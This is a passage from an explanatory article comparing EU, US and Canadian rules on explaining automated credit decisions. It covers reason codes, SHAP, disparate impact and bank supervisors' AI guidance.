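Two newer laws go further in some respects. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) summarises one of them, the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026. When a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, consumers can ask for a clear explanation, a human's attention and a review of the decision. The data protection right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, although the court interprets this broadly, counting a credit agency's score as a decision if the lender gives it a determining role. The new directive requires only that automated processing be involved, so it also covers the common arrangement where a loan officer signs off on a model's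 recommendation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers systems the Act lists as high-risk, which include those that evaluate creditworthiness but not those that detect fraud. As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, but it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, so delaying those rules would probably delay the right in practice.

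### Reasons for refusal in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Sexton (2026), in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*, quotes the lawyer Peter Idziak, who advises mortgage companies that "The AI said so" is not a reason either.

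The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. A lender can look for the inputs on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed. For a linear score with independent inputs, the first method ranks the inputs exactly as SHAP does. District has the lowest SHAP value of the loan applicant's three inputs, so the lender would name the address in the letter. The second method gives the same reason.

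In this example, the American letter would reveal the most questionable input, the address, which a European letter built around an income counterfactual might omit. But the American letter could give that reason in a single word or phrase. The commentary advises against listing more than four reasons and says that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The applicant would learn that the address mattered, but not that it was decisive, that more income would have offset it, or that it stands in for ethnicity.

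If the model is complex, the lender's listed reasons may also be wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem means that a single SHAP value can't guarantee even the direction of an input's local effect. The commentary's methods compare an applicant with an average, so they have the same limit when applied to a flexible model.

The duty to give reasons remains, but American regulators have withdrawn support for the kind of evidence that exposed the health-cost score. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that, from 21 July 2026, the regulation no longer recognises disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because of its effects on a group. NCLC, an American consumer law centre, objects that the test had been in the regulation since 1977 and that courts and Congress had consistently supported it. The Office of the Comptroller of the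 Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had already told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Drops "Disparate Impact" Oversight*.

This combination makes bias detection depend more on explanations. A bank that used the loan score would have to tell the applicant that the address counted, but its federal examiner would not ask how approval rates differ between groups A and B. Refused applicants can't easily discover that difference themselves, because each sees only their own letter and not the bank's other decisions.

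### What bank supervisors ask for

Supervisors can require a bank to understand its models even where applicants have no right to inspect them. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the guidance that American regulators had used since 2011 and withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models. The new guidance covers ordinary statistical and machine-learning models and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It discusses how banks should test and monitor their models, but it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it.

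The April guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which are the main subject of OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), released in November. The US government now uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general. The framework helps examiners assess how banks use such systems, including for credit decisions and fraud detection. It would therefore be more relevant to a language model that reads loan applications than to a conventional scorecard.

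Soon afterwards, Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework does not deal with models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). It also said that the OCC had neglected the responsibility of bank boards and was inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

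The framework's text partly supports these objections. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, the framework does acknowledge that a system's complexity can make an outcome harder to explain, and it lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when classifying risks. But the framework says only what a bank "may" or "could" do, and it creates no new requirements. Similarly, boards may assign responsibilities and set a risk appetite for AI. The suggestion about risk appetite fits poorly with OCC (2026), which tells banks they need not define a separate one.

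Supervision can be strong even where written guidance is weak. Sexton cites a Reuters report from June 2026 that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks in routine examinations how they use AI in lending and what human oversight they have. Consumer protection law also still applies. What examiners do with the answers is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the questions have led a bank to change a model.

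Canada is taking a similar approach later, with Guideline E-23 from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers AI and machine-learning models at federally regulated banks and insurers, which are expected to apply stricter controls to riskier models. It gives refused borrowers no right to an explanation.

### Whether the required explanations are useful

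An explanation can meet a legal duty without helping the person who receives it. SmarterArticles discusses three works from 2026 that suggest this is common. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber reviewed research that tries to connect explanation methods with the law and concluded that most of it fails. The legal scholar Łukasz Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Freiesleben and colleagues proved that common explanation methods can't establish whether a particular refusal was a mistake.

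The right can still help applicants find errors in their data. Freiesleben and colleagues' own proposals depend on applicants seeing their recorded data, and the European court's ruling entitles applicants to know which data a company used. An applicant whose letter lists the address as a reason might notice that the bank has recorded the wrong district. Any faithful explanation that names the inputs and shows their recorded values makes this possible, even if the applicant doesn't understand the formula.

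Such corrections may matter most for people with short credit histories. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) notes that lenders increasingly judge these applicants on alternative data, which can give a better picture of their finances but can also be wrong.

Explanations are much less likely to help an applicant discover discrimination. CK could find out which data Dun & Bradstreet had used, but not how it had scored thousands of other people. Better Markets has asked for an explanation of every refusal that involves AI and for independent audits of lending models, which can compare results across applicants in a way that individual explanations can't.

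Lenders could measure directly whether their letters are useful. A bank could randomly assign refused applicants to receive a list of reasons, a counterfactual, or their recorded data with an invitation to correct it. It could then count how many people in each group found an error, how many later obtained a loan, and how many of those repaid it.
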